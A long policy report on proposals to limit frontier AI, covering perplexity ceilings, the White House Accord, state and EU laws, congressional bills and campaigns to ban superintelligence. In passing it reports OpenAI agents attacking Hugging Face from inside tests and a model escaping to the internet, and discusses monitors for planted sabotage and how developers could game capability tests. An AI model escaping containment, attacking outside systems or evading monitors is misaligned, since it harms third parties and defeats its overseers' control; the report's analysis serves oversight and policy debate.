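Nobody has yet said what a "successor" must be able to do, so it is not a concrete milestone. OpenAI already runs detectors on its models' internal activity, and a company in a hurry could declare that these qualify. A stricter milestone might require a monitor to work on models that write out none of their reasoning, catching, say, 99 of every 100 acts of sabotage planted by outside testers, with few false alarms. Even then, developers would have to show that the monitor works on models below the ceiling and then rely on it for models above the ceiling, which might have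 abilities that nobody had tested it against.

### Comparing one company's score with another's

A shared limit needs a score that is comparable across companies, and log-perplexity per token is not. Suppose a second company's tokenizer splits "total" in the same line of code into two tokens. If its model gives the whole line the same probability, 0.1, the total surprise is still 2.30 nats, but the company divides it by four tokens instead of three. Its score is 0.58 instead of 0.77, although its model is no better. Lambert points out that a developer can reduce perplexity just by changing the vocabulary size.

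Companies could easily fix this by reporting bits per byte, as Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft suggested. This measure divides the total surprise by the number of bytes in the text. The line of code takes up 13 bytes, so both models would score 0.26 bits per byte.

Microsoft was also the first company to follow OpenAI's example. Mowshowitz quotes Suleyman's announcement that the base model of MAI-2 (the model after pre-training) scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test data, close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. The two scores are directly comparable because Microsoft uses the same tokenizer and OpenAI let it use the data. Suleyman called this a special case. The result also made Microsoft look good by putting its model near a leading one, so its publication does not show that a company would publish a score that was embarrassing or revealed a secret lead.

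Test data is a harder problem than tokenizers. A model trained on a lot of code will do better on OpenAI's code than one trained mainly on novels or scientific papers, whatever their general ability. Pachocki accepts this and hopes that developers can find ways to compare models across different data. An independent body could hold a varied collection of recent, unpublished text and test every company's base model on it. It would have to keep replacing the text, because anything a company has seen could end up in its next training run. Mowshowitz would start by tracking scores across one company's models, which he thinks is already useful even if no one can yet compare them with another company's.

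### What the score misses

Mint's *Explained* reproduces Pachocki's own list of weaknesses. The most damaging for a limit is that step-by-step reasoning makes a model drastically more capable without reducing perplexity at all. Mowshowitz concludes from the published series that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from reasoning and the later stages of training. A ceiling set just beyond GPT-4 in 2023 would therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed most of what made later models more powerful.

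The same could happen at the next ceiling. Developers that stopped pre-training at 0.7 could compete on reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and larger teams of agents, none of which would affect the score. The attack on Hugging Face suggests how much harm a model can do without reaching that level. An internal model about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol was mainly responsible, and Suleyman's comparison puts Sol's base model near 0.82. If the internal model had a similar score, a first limit at 0.7 would not have applied to it. Pachocki allows for this to some extent by also basing the limit on "other measurements", but those would have to cover about half of what makes a model capable, and he has not named them.

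Perplexity rewards cautious guessing as well as correct guessing. Two hypothetical models, both more lopsided than real ones, show this. The first always gives the right token a probability of 0.45 and a particular wrong token 0.55. Its first choice is always wrong, yet it scores 0.80, where lower is better. The second gives the right token 0.6 nine times out of ten, but only 0.001 the tenth time, when it puts nearly all the probability on something else. Its first choice is right 90% of the time, yet it scores 1.15.

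Citing researchers at Google DeepMind, PYMNTS reports that a low perplexity score does not prove a model is accurate. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that perplexity can favour a less accurate model over a more confident one if the second model's accuracy does not rise enough to match its confidence. The paper came out in January, ten months before the proposal, so it does not assess perplexity as a safety limit. Its finding matters more for ranking two similar models than for telling GPT-4 from its successors.

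Finally, some of the text is unpredictable in principle, so there is a floor below which no model's score can fall, but nobody knows where it is. As models approach it, smaller improvements in the score will mean larger gains in ability. If the floor is 0.6, going from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of the avoidable error (from 0.16 to 0.08). If it is 0.4, the same step would remove only 22% (from 0.36 to 0.28). If negotiators spaced their limits evenly, the last few could therefore permit far larger jumps in ability than the first.

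### Self-reporting and cheating

Every score published so far comes from the company that built the model. Outsiders generally cannot repeat the test, because companies sell access to their finished models but not their base models. Embedded evaluators could easily repeat it if a company let them run their own text through the base model. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI suspects that METR's unredacted assessment of Anthropic already contains equivalent scores, though he says he has no private information.

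Companies normally want a good score, and the worry is that they have trained on the test. Under a ceiling, a company close to the limit would instead want its model to look worse than it is. It could leave text that resembles the test data out of pre-training and add it later. It could also add noise to the model's predictions during the test. If a tenth of every prediction came from random guessing, the score would rise by about 0.1 (−ln 0.9), making a model at 0.68 appear weaker, at 0.78. The company could remove the noise afterwards without reducing the model's capability.

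An inspector with direct access to the weights could catch the second trick but would find the first harder to prove, because a company can have ordinary reasons for changing its data. The line between pre-training and later training also depends partly on how the stages are labelled, and Pachocki acknowledges that new algorithms can blur it. A workable rule would have to require tests at several points in training, including after any later stage that used large amounts of new text.

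### Perplexity compared with a FLOP count

The international authority that OpenAI proposed in 2023 would have relied partly on tracking computing power. Perplexity avoids the main fault of a limit on computing power, because better pre-training algorithms also lower a model's score. A METR employee who writes as Tenobrus, speaking personally, was unsure that perplexity is exactly the right measure for pacing, but thought it much better than computing power alone, because a large part of the recent acceleration seems to come from using that power more efficiently. His colleague Ajeya Cotra called perplexity a natural basis for limits and hoped that other companies would publish their models' scores.

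**Two ways to set a limit**

| | FLOP count | Log-perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Computation that goes into training | Quality of the model's predictions |
| When a developer knows it | Before the run | During the run, though smaller runs allow a forecast |
| Better algorithms | Misses them | Captures those that improve pre-training |
| Reinforcement learning | Counts it, if the rule covers all of training | Misses it |
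| Longer reasoning in use | Misses it | Misses it |
| Comparison between companies | Fairly simple | Needs common text and a common unit |
| What a checker needs | Evidence about chips and their use | Access to the base model |

The last row matters most for an agreement between rivals or hostile states. A compute cap, such as the one in the draft treaty, relies on governments being able to look for large concentrations of chips without seeing anyone's model. To check perplexity, an outsider needs access to the model itself, the company's most valuable secret. Companies that already admit evaluators might accept this, but it is hard to imagine the United States and China giving each other such access soon. The two measures would work better together. Regulators could use a FLOP count to identify the training runs that need testing, then use perplexity and tests of dangerous abilities to decide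 whether each run may continue.

### What is missing

Pachocki gave neither a first limit nor a date. Constantin found that Altman and Brockman's post did not specify a limit either, or who would check compliance, or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites Reuters as observing that the proposal does not specify what the milestone is, how anyone would measure it or who would verify it. In a post quoted by NDTV Profit, Altman called the plan a "high-level idea" whose details "will matter a lot".

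The choice of a first limit will be contentious because it determines who has to stop. If the limit were 0.7, the leading companies would soon reach it and everyone else could catch up, so the rule would do little to protect incumbents, unlike compulsory audits. OpenAI has published its scores but most of its rivals have not, so outsiders can't tell whether a given limit would stop OpenAI or Anthropic first, or whether one of them has already passed it with an internal model. Altman and Brockman also want to limit superintelligence relative to people, but perplexity can't measure that because it only compares models with one another.

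Mowshowitz has called on Anthropic and Google to publish their scores. Anthropic has said it prefers evaluations of capabilities, but he notes that it has not named a specific alternative. Its silence may have a legal reason. Anthropic is in a quiet period until 14 December after its sale of shares, and investors could ask why any figures it published now were not in the prospectus. If it still has neither published its scores nor proposed another measure some weeks after that date, the quiet period will no longer explain its silence.

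Even without a limit, publishing regular, checked scores would let each company see whether its rivals were still pushing ahead in pre-training, which could give it the confidence to slow down too. OpenAI has made a start, at some disadvantage to itself, because competitors now know more about where it stands. But a joint ceiling would need more than information. Among agreements on the rate of progress, this type carries the most antitrust risk, and the first company to cross the ceiling would gain whatever abilities lie beyond it. OpenAI has proposed no penalty to offset that gain, and has not said whether the others would still have to stop once one developer had crossed it.

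## The White House Accord and the laws already in force

No other developer has agreed to OpenAI's ceiling. The leading American companies have signed one joint document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, but it sets no limit on how capable a model may become or how quickly. Binding laws in the European Union and several American states do not limit training either. Most require developers to disclose what they are doing, and only the European law lets an official order a model off the market.

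### What the six companies signed

President Trump signed the Accord with Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Zuckerberg of Meta, Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft's Nadella attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The term "super intelligence" is misleading here, because the Accord concerns today's frontier models. Trump ordered federal agencies the same day to use the term in place of "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026).

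The text is one page long. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of it, including the four "layers of controls and audits" that each company promised to set up.

**The Accord's four layers**

| Layer | What each company promised | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor capabilities and alignment in training and deployment; keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | What level of ability or misbehaviour is too dangerous |
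| Internal team | Check that the controls work and fix any problems | Whether the team can halt a project |
| External auditor or evaluator | Have an independent party assess whether the controls work as intended | How much the auditor sees and may publish |
| Board committee | Have independent directors receive the reports and make sure problems are fixed | How soon, and what happens if they are not |

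The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), from the law firm Crowell & Moring, warns that even these meetings may raise antitrust concerns, given the lawsuits over the companies' alleged coordination on pace.

Nothing in the four layers limits capability or pace. The auditor assesses whether a company's controls work as the company intended, so weak controls would pass if they did. The strongest wording concerns hacking, and a company that took it literally would have to stop a model whenever it could not guarantee that the model would stay out of other people's systems. But the text doesn't mention stopping, and the signatories had reason to know how hard that would be to guarantee. OpenAI signed nine days into the pause that followed its model's escape to the internet, and it resumed training two days after signing.

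The Accord covers training as well as release, which many safety promises do not. Its third layer could also bring outside auditors into companies that have never allowed them in. Anthropic probably meets that layer's requirement already through its arrangement with METR, so the Accord adds little in its case.

### Who oversees it, and what has happened since

Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the government does not appoint the auditor and that the text specifies no common testing method. Trump called the Accord morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Vice President JD Vance preferred working with the companies over regulating them, Robles reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (2026). The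 signatories accepted that it might make sense to turn the four layers into law "over time".

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Its four leaders include Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Andrew Ferguson of the FTC, whose agency is investigating several of the signatories. According to Crowell & Moring, the group has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, so its report is due around 1 February 2027.

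The group met the six companies on 3 December and they agreed on the first dates, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and each company "will aim" to have its board committee review compliance by then.

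These dates make the Accord easier to check than it was in September, because anyone can ask on 1 January which companies have named an auditor. It will be much harder to find out what the auditors discover, because none of the undertakings requires a company to publish an audit. The companies will also write the minimum standards themselves.

A separate arrangement, also voluntary, lets the government look at models before their release. Trump set it up by executive order on 2 June, less than two weeks after postponing a ceremony over concerns about a similar policy, according to O'Brien's *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (2026). Officials discussed the details with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia in August but had no plan to make them public, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026). In September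 a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to publish the framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). While the terms stay secret, outsiders can't tell whether an official who found a dangerous model could do more than advise the company not to release it.

### How companies kept their earlier promises

The Accord is the third such set of promises in just over three years. In July 2023 President Biden obtained eight commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies' promises included testing models before release, protecting unreleased weights from theft, reporting what their models could and could not do, and developing ways to mark AI-generated content. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024, according to the White House fact sheet *Biden-Harris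 Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). O'Brien and Miller, reporting for the Associated Press in 2023, pointed out that the companies had not specified who would audit them or hold them to account.

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 were stricter. Each company promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not contain, and to publish a framework for keeping those risks below thresholds it set itself.

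**Three sets of voluntary promises**

| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 7 companies, later 16 | 16 companies, later 20 | 6 companies |
| Main content | Testing, security, public reporting | Risk thresholds and a published framework | Internal controls, audits, board oversight |
| When to stop | No condition | If risks cannot be kept below the company's thresholds | No condition |
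| Outside check | Some outside testing; no auditor named | Left largely to each company | An auditor the company hires |
| Legal penalty | None | None | None |

The 2026 Accord is therefore weaker than the Seoul commitments on the point that matters most for a limit. Trump and the six companies did not repeat the Seoul promise in it. All six companies had made that promise in Seoul or afterwards, and the Accord does not release them from it.

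*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measured how well companies had kept their 2023 promises. It scored the public disclosures of all 16 companies against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments. The average score was 52%, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, with 11 of the 16 companies scoring zero.

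A zero here means that the researchers found no public evidence of security, so a company that scored zero may still have some. Companies have good reasons not to describe their defences in detail, so the study probably underestimates what they do to prevent theft. It is more reliable for promises to publish something. Its main lesson also applies to the Accord, because outsiders cannot score a company on audits that it keeps to itself.

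*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the twelve frameworks that companies had published under the Seoul commitments. It used 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, so much of the shortfall came from not adopting practices that a competitor already used. The companies had promised in Seoul to stop under certain conditions, but nearly all of them failed to specify a level of capability at which they would pause development.

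These scores depend on the choice of criteria, and a company could act more carefully than its framework requires. OpenAI and Anthropic did hold back work in 2026. But if a company promises to stop without saying at what point, nobody can show that it has broken the promise. Even an apparent breach has had few consequences. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published a safety report. Google replied that it was honouring its commitments, and the matter ended there.

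### What binding law requires

Developers that ignore a law can at least be fined. The European Union's AI Act imposes special duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses such a risk. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set their threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP and reserve their main duties for companies with annual revenue above $500 million.

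**Three laws on frontier models**

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | More than 10²⁵ FLOP (presumed systemic risk) | More than 10²⁶ FLOP and $500 million in revenue for the main duties | The same |
| Main duties | Test the model; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; secure the model | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report on each new model; report critical incidents | Much the same, with filings to a new state office |
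| Deadline for incidents | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| In force | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

The thresholds are far above the draft treaty's 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B exceed the treaty's limit but fall below the European threshold and well below the American ones. Safe Superintelligence intends to sell nothing until it has built superintelligence, so under SB 53's revenue test it could train a model above 10²⁶ FLOP without having to publish a safety framework.

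Fines differ even more than thresholds. For a hypothetical developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, the maximum European fine is $1.5 billion, or eleven days' revenue. A single $1 million fine in California is about ten minutes' revenue. The California fine would not outweigh what a developer could gain by racing, though the publicity and the risk of lawsuits might cost it more than the fine itself.

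Crowell & Moring single out Illinois' SB 315 for requiring safety audits in addition to the transparency plans and incident reports common to the recent state laws. An auditor can discover that a company's practices don't match its published framework, which can't be learned from reading the framework alone.

California's SB 813 began as a bill to let the state approve private bodies that would assess AI models. In October, Crowell & Moring reported that California had just enacted a process for validating AI auditors. This matters because all current arrangements, including the Accord, let developers choose their own inspectors. But approving auditors does not in itself require developers to hire them, and it gives auditors no authority over training.

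### Which laws can stop a model

A duty to test or audit makes it more likely that someone finds a danger, and a duty to disclose lets outsiders see it, but neither gives anyone the authority to act on it. Among these laws, the EU AI Act grants that authority most clearly. Article 93 lets the European Commission ask a developer to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and a developer that refuses can be fined.

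This power doesn't cover research and development before a model goes on sale, which the Act exempts. The Commission could therefore keep a model from European customers while the company went on training its successor in California. A developer could also give up European sales and keep selling the model elsewhere. Losing European sales would be expensive, which gives the Commission real influence, but it can't order a halt to a training run in another country.

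A voluntary code that accompanies the Act applies earlier, while a model is still being developed. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to continue developing a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. The Commission's AI Office can ask to see the reasoning behind that judgement, which is more scrutiny than the Seoul commitments brought. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI have signed the chapter, and Meta has refused.

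SB 53 lets California enforce the same kind of promise, but more weakly. The state can fine a large developer for failing to follow its own published framework, so a company whose framework included a rule for pausing would break the law by ignoring it. The company can still revise the framework if it publishes and explains the change. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its general promise to pause, which shows how easily a developer can drop such a rule once it becomes inconvenient. The law may even discourage firm promises, since making them exposes a company to fines.

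American states have twice come close to prohibiting the release of dangerous AI models. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, which would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. New York's legislature included a similar ban in the RAISE Act in 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed it before she signed the act. The power to block training, which Amodei proposed in November, would be new to American law.

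### The dispute over state laws

These modest state laws may not last. The Trump administration and many technology companies want a federal law that would override them, a step known as preemption. They argue that fifty different sets of rules raise costs and slow American companies in their competition with China. Opponents reply that Congress has passed no comparable protections, so overriding the state laws would leave nothing in their place.

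Two attempts to override state AI laws have already failed in Congress. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill, and a later attempt to attach preemption to a defence bill also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Trump then issued an executive order in December 2025 that told federal agencies to challenge "onerous" state laws and consider withholding grants from states that kept them, according to Lau, Tolentino and colleagues (2026) in *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Governors of both parties objected, and Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, argued that an executive order cannot block a state from legislating.

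Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a compromise. Their 269-page discussion draft of June 2026 would bar states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models, but let them regulate how people use AI. In return, developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish safety plans and give licensed auditors full access to their records, staff and systems every six months. The maximum fine would be $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Fines for a single violation that continued for a year could reach $365 million.

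Labour unions, consumer advocates and a commission of House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, Tech Times reports. A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

The bargain has benefits and drawbacks for anyone who wants to limit superintelligence. The audits and daily fines would be stronger than anything in SB 53, though the audit duties would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. But states would lose the power to regulate training, which is where a limit on superintelligence has to apply. They could still regulate uses, but that would do little to limit superintelligence. Amodei's version of a federal law would avoid much of this problem by setting a minimum that states could exceed.

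### Bills in Congress

The sponsors have since split the draft into separate bills. The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, covers frontier models. Obernolte introduced it on 23 July with five original cosponsors, including Trahan. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), it keeps the draft's independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, and places greater duties on larger developers. It would not cap computing power or capability.

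The bill as introduced may let officials intervene only when a catastrophe is imminent. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification and welcomed the bill, implies this by saying it wants the government to be able to make companies close gaps in their safeguards early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". Officials would then have to notice the danger in time, and METR's difficulty in measuring the abilities most relevant to AI research is a reason to doubt that they would.

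In September Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and thought a combined package could reach the House floor in December, as Saxena reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). That schedule was already tight, because any bill that has not passed both chambers lapses when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. The package's content has better prospects than its schedule suggests, because both large developers and safety advocates support auditing and disclosure.

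Bills that would restrict development directly have less support. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would forbid developers to release any model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP unless they took part in a federal testing programme, and would fine violators at least $1 million a day. It would also have the Department of Energy draw up options, including nationalisation, for preventing or managing superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise. Although the bill names superintelligence, it would immediately restrict only the release of models and leave any restriction on training to a later Congress.

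In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed the blunter measure of halting construction of new AI data centres until Congress passed safeguards. This would slow the growth of computing power but would not restrict how developers use the chips they already have. Developers could keep training larger models in existing centres for some time, and better algorithms would make each chip more productive.

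Trump would have to sign either bill, or Congress would have to override his veto with two-thirds of both chambers. Since he opposes a slowdown, neither is likely to become law while he is president unless an incident changes his mind. Sam Liccardo, a House Democrat whose priority is catastrophic risk, said at the September event that he had not yet seen any serious AI bill reach the floor.

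## The call to prohibit superintelligence

No law forbids building superintelligence. The best-known call for a ban is the Statement on Superintelligence, released on 22 October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology.

### What the Statement asks and who signed it

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls, in a single sentence, for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that would be lifted only on two conditions. Scientists would have to reach a "broad" consensus that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and the public would have to give its "strong" buy-in. Its preamble describes superintelligence in the usual way, by how far it would outperform people.

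More than 800 people had signed the Statement by the day of its release, according to Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025). The total had passed 50,000 when the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported on the Statement. The counter on the Statement's website later passed 71,000, including 5,000 signatures that the campaign group Ekō collected for the same petition. Anyone can sign online, so the total is poor evidence of public opinion.

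The call's signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared computer science's top prize; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser; and Mike Mullen, a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The conservative commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck also signed. Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'* describes their inclusion as an attempt to appeal to Trump's movement.

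FLI's announcement, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, names no head of a frontier developer among the signatories. Yet Aguirre (2025) points out in *Keep the Future Human* that the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all signed a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. These leaders probably disagree with the campaigners more about whether to prohibit superintelligence than about how dangerous it is.

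In November 2025, OpenAI wrote in a blog post that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to align and control them, according to Das (2025) in *Superintelligence can result in catastrophic risks, warns OpenAI*. This is close to the first condition, but the Statement would forbid development, which covers much more than deployment. A rule about deployment would not have applied to the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they did so from inside the company's tests.

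The Statement doesn't specify what would have to stop when a ban began. In *New statement calls for not building superintelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz took it to forbid only actions with a substantial chance of being the immediate cause of superintelligence, and thought that any reasonable version would barely affect AI development. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed, called it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". This narrow reading was easier to defend in 2025. AI now does a large share of the work of building AI, and a developer may not know in advance which training run will produce a runaway improvement, so even a narrow ban could affect ordinary frontier training.

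### The 2023 letter

FLI had made a more modest request in March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. Its open letter asked all AI laboratories to pause the training of anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and more than 30,000 people signed it. *Yeni yapay zeka bildirisi beklenmedik kesimleri birleştirdi* (Cuthbertson, 2026) reports that the industry ignored the letter and that some signatories later started their own AI ventures. The best-known example is Musk, who started xAI.

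Unlike the Statement, the letter set a recognisable threshold and a minimum length for the pause. But it relied on competitors to stop voluntarily and at the same time, and it set no penalty for those who carried on. A prohibition needs governments, and FLI has since looked for allies who can put pressure on them. In March 2026 it helped organise the Pro-Human AI Declaration, a list of 34 principles. The organisers deliberately left out the industry representatives who had joined earlier appeals. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) lists teachers' and actors' unions and religious groups among its supporters. According to The News International's *2026 Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), the declaration repeats the Statement's two conditions.

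### What the campaigns would ban

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposes the broadest ban. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book by two MIRI leaders, defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test for that ability, so MIRI would stop large training runs and some research long before anyone reached it. MIRI advises governments against smaller first steps that only preserve the option of a later shutdown, because it doubts that the danger will become much clearer in time. Its staff are nevertheless working on such steps in case governments prefer them.

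Aguirre, who runs FLI, would also stop short of superintelligence. His 2025 essay argues against building any AI that combines high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence at or above the level of the best humans. Developers could still make what he calls tool AI, which lacks at least one of the three or has them only to a controllable degree. He would cap the computing power used to train and run AI, and hold developers of the riskiest systems strictly liable for harm. In his September 2026 *Statement*, he urged every country to license AI systems before development and again before release, halt recursive self-improvement, and bar companies that fail basic safety requirements from its market. A country could take these steps without waiting for a treaty.

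ControlAI, a nonprofit led by Andrea Miotti, wants to ban superintelligence without restricting other AI. It has shown a draft bill to congressional offices of both parties. Miotti writes in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that the British MP Alex Sobel introduced the world's first bill to prohibit superintelligence on 8 September 2026. The bill would also require the United Kingdom to lead efforts towards an international ban. Senator Sanders and Representative Casar have announced similar legislation in the United States.

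Miotti describes superintelligence as swarms of autonomous systems that could outcompete humanity and that no human can control. If a law banned superintelligence under that definition, a developer could argue that its system was controllable and therefore exempt. The Statement avoids this problem because it defines superintelligence by ability alone and makes control a condition for lifting the ban.

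**What the main groups ask for**

| Group | What would stop | Route |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Large training runs and research that brings superintelligence closer | A treaty first |
| FLI | Superintelligence (the Statement); also autonomous general AI at top human level (Aguirre) | National rules now, with international agreements later |
| ControlAI | Superintelligence only | National bans, bilateral agreements, then a worldwide ban |
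| PauseAI, a volunteer protest movement | Training of the most powerful general systems | Public pressure for a treaty |
| AI Futures Project | Nothing permanently; superintelligence would wait until 2040 | Slower research, more transparency, power spread across more companies and countries |
| Center for AI Safety | Nothing outright; it wants a global slowdown | International agreements |

The last two groups share many of the same fears but don't ask for a prohibition. The AI Futures Project thinks people can't prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The Center for AI Safety is collecting signatures through Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, a campaign fronted by popular video creators.

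### What the polls measure

FLI released a poll of Americans with the Statement, and another poll of American voters appeared alongside the Declaration.

**American opinion, by question**

| What people were asked about | Result |
|---|---|
| Keeping the status quo of unregulated development (2025) | 5% in favour |
| No superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable (2025) | 64% in favour |
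| Robust regulation (2025) | 73% in favour |
| Legal responsibility of companies for harm (2026) | 72% in favour |
| Human control or faster development (2026) | 8 to 1 for control |

Max Tegmark, FLI's co-founder, summed up the first poll by saying that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. He appears to have counted everyone who did not choose the status quo, including people who were unsure. Only 64% favoured waiting for scientific agreement, so 31% of the sample rejected or doubted the status quo without supporting a conditional ban. The ratio of 8 to 1 leaves out people who chose neither side, and it measures a general preference for control, which someone who opposes any ban could share.

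The sample size and exact questions are in a separate document, not the announcement, and campaigners had an interest in the result. None of the reported figures shows how many people would still want to wait if waiting delayed cures or if China kept developing superintelligence. Opponents of a ban stress these drawbacks most, and support would probably fall if a question mentioned them. The polls are better evidence that Americans dislike an unregulated race than that they would accept the drawbacks of a long prohibition.

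### When a ban would end

The Statement makes public support a condition for lifting the ban, so the problem of wording would return in any decision about whether to lift it. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examines how such a decision could work, assuming that NATO's members and China have agreed to cap the computing power used in training, that some weaker states remain outside, and that no party can remotely shut down another's chips. Under these assumptions, the main penalty for cheating is a damaged reputation.

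According to Finke, a good exit condition has four properties. The most important is accuracy, meaning that the condition is met only when the risks have really fallen, even if companies try to satisfy it on paper or opponents of AI try to block it. The second is sovereignty, because a state is less likely to join, and more likely to cheat, if it cannot leave when its own assessment changes. The third is verifiability, meaning that all parties can agree on whether the condition has been met. The fourth is precedent in earlier treaties.

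Earlier treaties offer little guidance on when a prohibition should end. Finke reviewed agreements from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement and found none that sets out when its purpose would be achieved and the whole treaty could end. Their exit clauses mostly cover how a dissatisfied state may leave. The United States used such a clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and many states still don't recognise North Korea's 2003 withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

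**Finke's grades for seven exit options**

| Option | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No exit condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
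| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions to be set later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

A fixed time limit and an absence of incidents are both easy to check, but each has weaknesses. Under a time limit, developers could spend the last months preparing for a burst of training. If the test is an absence of incidents, a group that wanted to keep the ban could cause one, and years of safe use under a cap provide little evidence about models above it. Progress in preparedness, which includes both safety research and society's ability to cope, is the only option with high accuracy, but nobody yet knows how to measure it well.

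Finke therefore recommends imposing the cap at once and agreeing later on the conditions for lifting it. The agreement would run for five years while a new organisation worked out those conditions, which would cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic social disruption. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A state could withdraw after extraordinary events with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest builders have taken to complete a frontier data centre. This would give members some warning if an outsider began to catch up.

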